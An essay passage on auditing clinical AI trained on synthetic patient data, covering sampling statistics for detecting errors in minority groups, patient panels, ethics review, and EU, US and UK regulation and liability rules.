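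A hospital can estimate how often its software misses a disease, without relying on its own records, by testing a random sample of patients whom nobody suspects of having it. Suppose the software gives 20,000 people a year a low risk score and 100 of them are having a heart attack. Giving a blood test to one in 20, chosen at random, would take 1,000 extra tests and find about five of the 100. This is expensive for the number of patients it helps directly, but the estimate does not depend on a patient complaining or a doctor having doubts.

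### What an audit of 500 patients can miss

A pilot in Utah shows how regulators might supervise clinical AI in stages. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. It is not known whether Nolla trained the AI on synthetic data, so the pilot is an example of oversight rather than of harm from synthetic data.

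The reviews do not rely on the patient to notice an error, because the physician examines the decision whether or not anyone has complained. Their ability to find errors depends on how many patients they cover. If a review of n patients finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is commonly approximated as 3/n. The table assumes that the physician finds no errors and that 5 per cent of the patients belong to a minority.

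| Patients reviewed | True error rate could be as high as | Minority patients among them | Their error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 | 45% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 25 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 250 | 1.2% |

If 500 reviews found no errors, the state could be confident that the AI makes mistakes for fewer than about one patient in 170. But only 25 of those reviews would be of minority patients, so the error rate for them could still be as high as about one in nine. If the AI got one in 20 minority patients wrong, there would be a 28 per cent chance that those 25 reviews found no errors.

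These figures also assume that the physician spots every error. A physician trained on pictures of light skin might miss the same things as software trained on such pictures. If the physician catches only half the errors, finding none in 25 patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to 23 per cent.

Sampling the groups equally would solve part of the problem without adding patients to the review. If the reviewer chose 250 of the 500 patients from the minority and 250 from everyone else, the limit would be 1.2 per cent for each group. The state would know a little less about the majority and far more about the minority. But someone has to decide in advance which groups to sample, and the company has to record who belongs to them.

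Utah's approach may be reasonable for acne creams, because most mistakes would do little lasting damage, but it would be a poor model for triage. Few patients who come to a clinic feeling sick are having a heart attack, so an audit of 500 patients provides almost no evidence about how often the software misses one. If 2 per cent are having a heart attack, the audit includes ten cases and, on average, only half a case from a minority group that makes up 5 per cent of patients. To conclude that the software misses fewer than one in ten heart attacks in that group, a hospital would need to see it catch 29 out of 29, which at these rates means reviewing about 29,000 patients. It is much more efficient to gather confirmed heart attack cases from many hospitals and check what score the software would have given each patient. But this method would still leave out heart attacks that nobody ever confirmed.

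The contract behind the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also preserves users' ordinary right to seek compensation for physical harm, apart from the relief it grants. It lasts twelve months and states that it does not endorse the company's AI. The right to seek compensation is useful, but only to users who realise that the AI harmed them.

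### Asking people who would notice

Other patients may recognise an error that the cleaner cannot. Susser and colleagues observe that synthetic data is usually meant to "take the people out", and they want to involve some of those people again. Under their proposal, a developer would submit its plan and a statement of the likely effects to members of the affected communities before creating the data. Communities would also audit the finished dataset and help design ways to repair trust when something goes wrong.

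A woman on the panel who once had a heart attack that felt like indigestion could ask why none of the synthetic patients describes anything similar. Her question would help protect the cleaner years before the cleaner fell ill. The panel would be less good at judging frequencies. If 3 per cent of heart attack records in the source data mention no chest pain, a set of 200 should contain about six such cases. After smoothing it would contain about two, and few readers would notice that four were missing. It therefore makes sense to count with software and ask the panel which symptoms, words or circumstances are absent or wrong.

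Patient panels face serious practical difficulties. Susser and colleagues admit that it may be hard to identify the communities a dataset will affect, and people with painless heart attacks are not a community in any ordinary sense. Panels also cost money and take time. Their members are likely to have free afternoons and some confidence in meetings, so the cleaner who works nights is less likely to take part. A developer might also use a panel's approval as a selling point while ignoring most of its advice, which would be another kind of diversity-washing.

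Much depends on whether the panel can refuse. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* argues that developers should consult Indigenous communities on any synthetic data about them, following the principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership and control suggest more than an advisory role. The paper also recognises that leaving these communities out of training data could make software less accurate for their members. A refusal could therefore harm patients, including some who had no vote in the decision.

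Recruiting real patients is slow, and it puts demands on people whom researchers have often treated badly. But testing needs fewer patients than training does. A few hundred confirmed heart attacks in group B would not be enough to train good triage software, but they would show fairly accurately how often it fails. A developer with a limited recruitment budget should probably spend it on the test set first. If testing shows that the software works badly for group B, the hospital at least knows not to rely on it for those patients.

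### Whether ethics committees should look

*Nature* reported in September 2025 that some medical research centres in Canada, the United States and Italy, including Washington University School of Medicine in St Louis, had waived the usual ethics review for research using synthetic patient data. Their main reason was that the data contains no real or traceable patient information. Waivers also speed up research and make it easier for hospitals to work together.

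The legal argument for a waiver is reasonable. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, covers research that involves living people or their identifiable private information. Susser and colleagues think it is unclear whether creating or using synthetic data counts as such research. If it does not, a committee may exceed its authority by insisting on review. Reviewing every harmless project might also be a poor use of the committee's time.

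The argument is weaker for data that is only partly synthetic. According to *Synthetic data in medicine*, European data protection law probably does not apply directly to fully synthetic data, but it does apply to datasets that keep some real values. Even fully synthetic data comes from a generator trained on real records. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, calls for an ethics committee's approval when researchers want to reuse identifiable data in ways that patients could not have foreseen and new consent is impractical. On that basis, a committee could review the generator once and then let researchers use its output freely.

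But ordinary ethics review would do little for the cleaner even without any waivers. It is meant to protect people who take part in research or whose records researchers use. She may be neither, and she comes to harm later, when a clinic uses the product. It would be more useful to require anyone who develops a clinical tool with the synthetic dataset to then test the tool on real patients, group by group. A committee could make this a condition of a waiver, though it would need a way to check whether developers complied.

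### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on training data, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out these rules from the AI Act, as amended in July 2026. Developers of high-risk AI must use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. They must document where the data came from, look for gaps and examine it for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a missed heart attack is recorded as reflux.

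These requirements pass the test because they apply whether or not a patient complains. However, Article 10 does not mention synthetic data, and it allows a developer to meet the standard with a combination of datasets. A developer could argue that a real dataset with few women like the cleaner becomes representative once synthetic records are added. A regulator could reply that records generated from those few women do not represent any others.

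The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions synthetic data. Developers often need sensitive information about real people, such as their ethnicity, to check for bias. They may use it only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot do the job effectively, and they must record why. This rule is meant to protect privacy, but a developer who tests only on synthetic patients may miss the failures that smoothing causes. A careful developer can give this as the reason for using real data. Hospitals may now run such checks under the same conditions, but the provision does not require them to.

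The amendment also delayed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Software already on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting the rules, unless its design changes significantly. Technical standards are late too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

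By 2028 the rules may have changed again. During the negotiations, some members of the European Parliament wanted to regulate medical AI mainly through the law on medical devices. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that medical AI would keep its "high-risk" label without any meaningful high-risk obligations. The industry body MedTech Europe preferred a single set of rules. Member states insisted on keeping both laws in force together, and MedTech Europe has since turned to the revision of the device law, where the Commission has proposed something close to what the industry wants. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept that proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced that the full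 Parliament would vote in December.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, could make real data easier to get. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to public bodies for access to health records from across the EU, including for training and testing medical AI. Pooling records would help with groups that are too small in any one hospital. The regulation also has a safeguard for patients who suspect nothing. A researcher who discovers something significant about a person's health must report it, and the institution that supplied the record can then inform the patient or her doctor. Someone studying the cleaner's real record might notice signs of an old heart attack and report them, which nobody could do for her with a synthetic copy.

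In the United States, the FDA can refuse to clear a device, which protects patients before they encounter it. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that makers of AI devices describe their training data and report performance for different patient groups, but guidance is not binding. Few public summaries mention race or ethnicity, which suggests that buyers still learn little.

A separate US rule, issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, applies to hospitals and clinics that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This is a sensible approach to tools that treat groups differently on purpose. It suits smoothing less well, because smoothing can disadvantage a group even when a tool uses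 none of these inputs. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital would have less reason to check for this kind of harm.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, relies more on monitoring devices after they go on sale. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to actively gather evidence on how their devices perform, as well as report serious incidents. Active follow-up can catch errors that go unreported because nobody notices them, provided the manufacturer's plan includes independent diagnoses and breaks the results down by group.

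Liability law is the last safeguard, since it applies after the injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link if she shows that it is likely.

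These rules would help the cleaner a great deal if she knew she had a case. Disclosure could reveal that the developer used synthetic data and never tested the software on women like her, but that evidence might not be enough to prove what caused her injury. In the example where a hospital replaced its software, there was a 43 per cent chance that the old version would have caught a given missed heart attack, and a court might not consider that likely. The threat of such claims may also make developers more careful, but less so with patients who seldom sue.

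The directive gives injured people three years to bring a claim, starting only when they know, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if the injury was slow to emerge, even if a patient still doesn't know that she had a heart attack.
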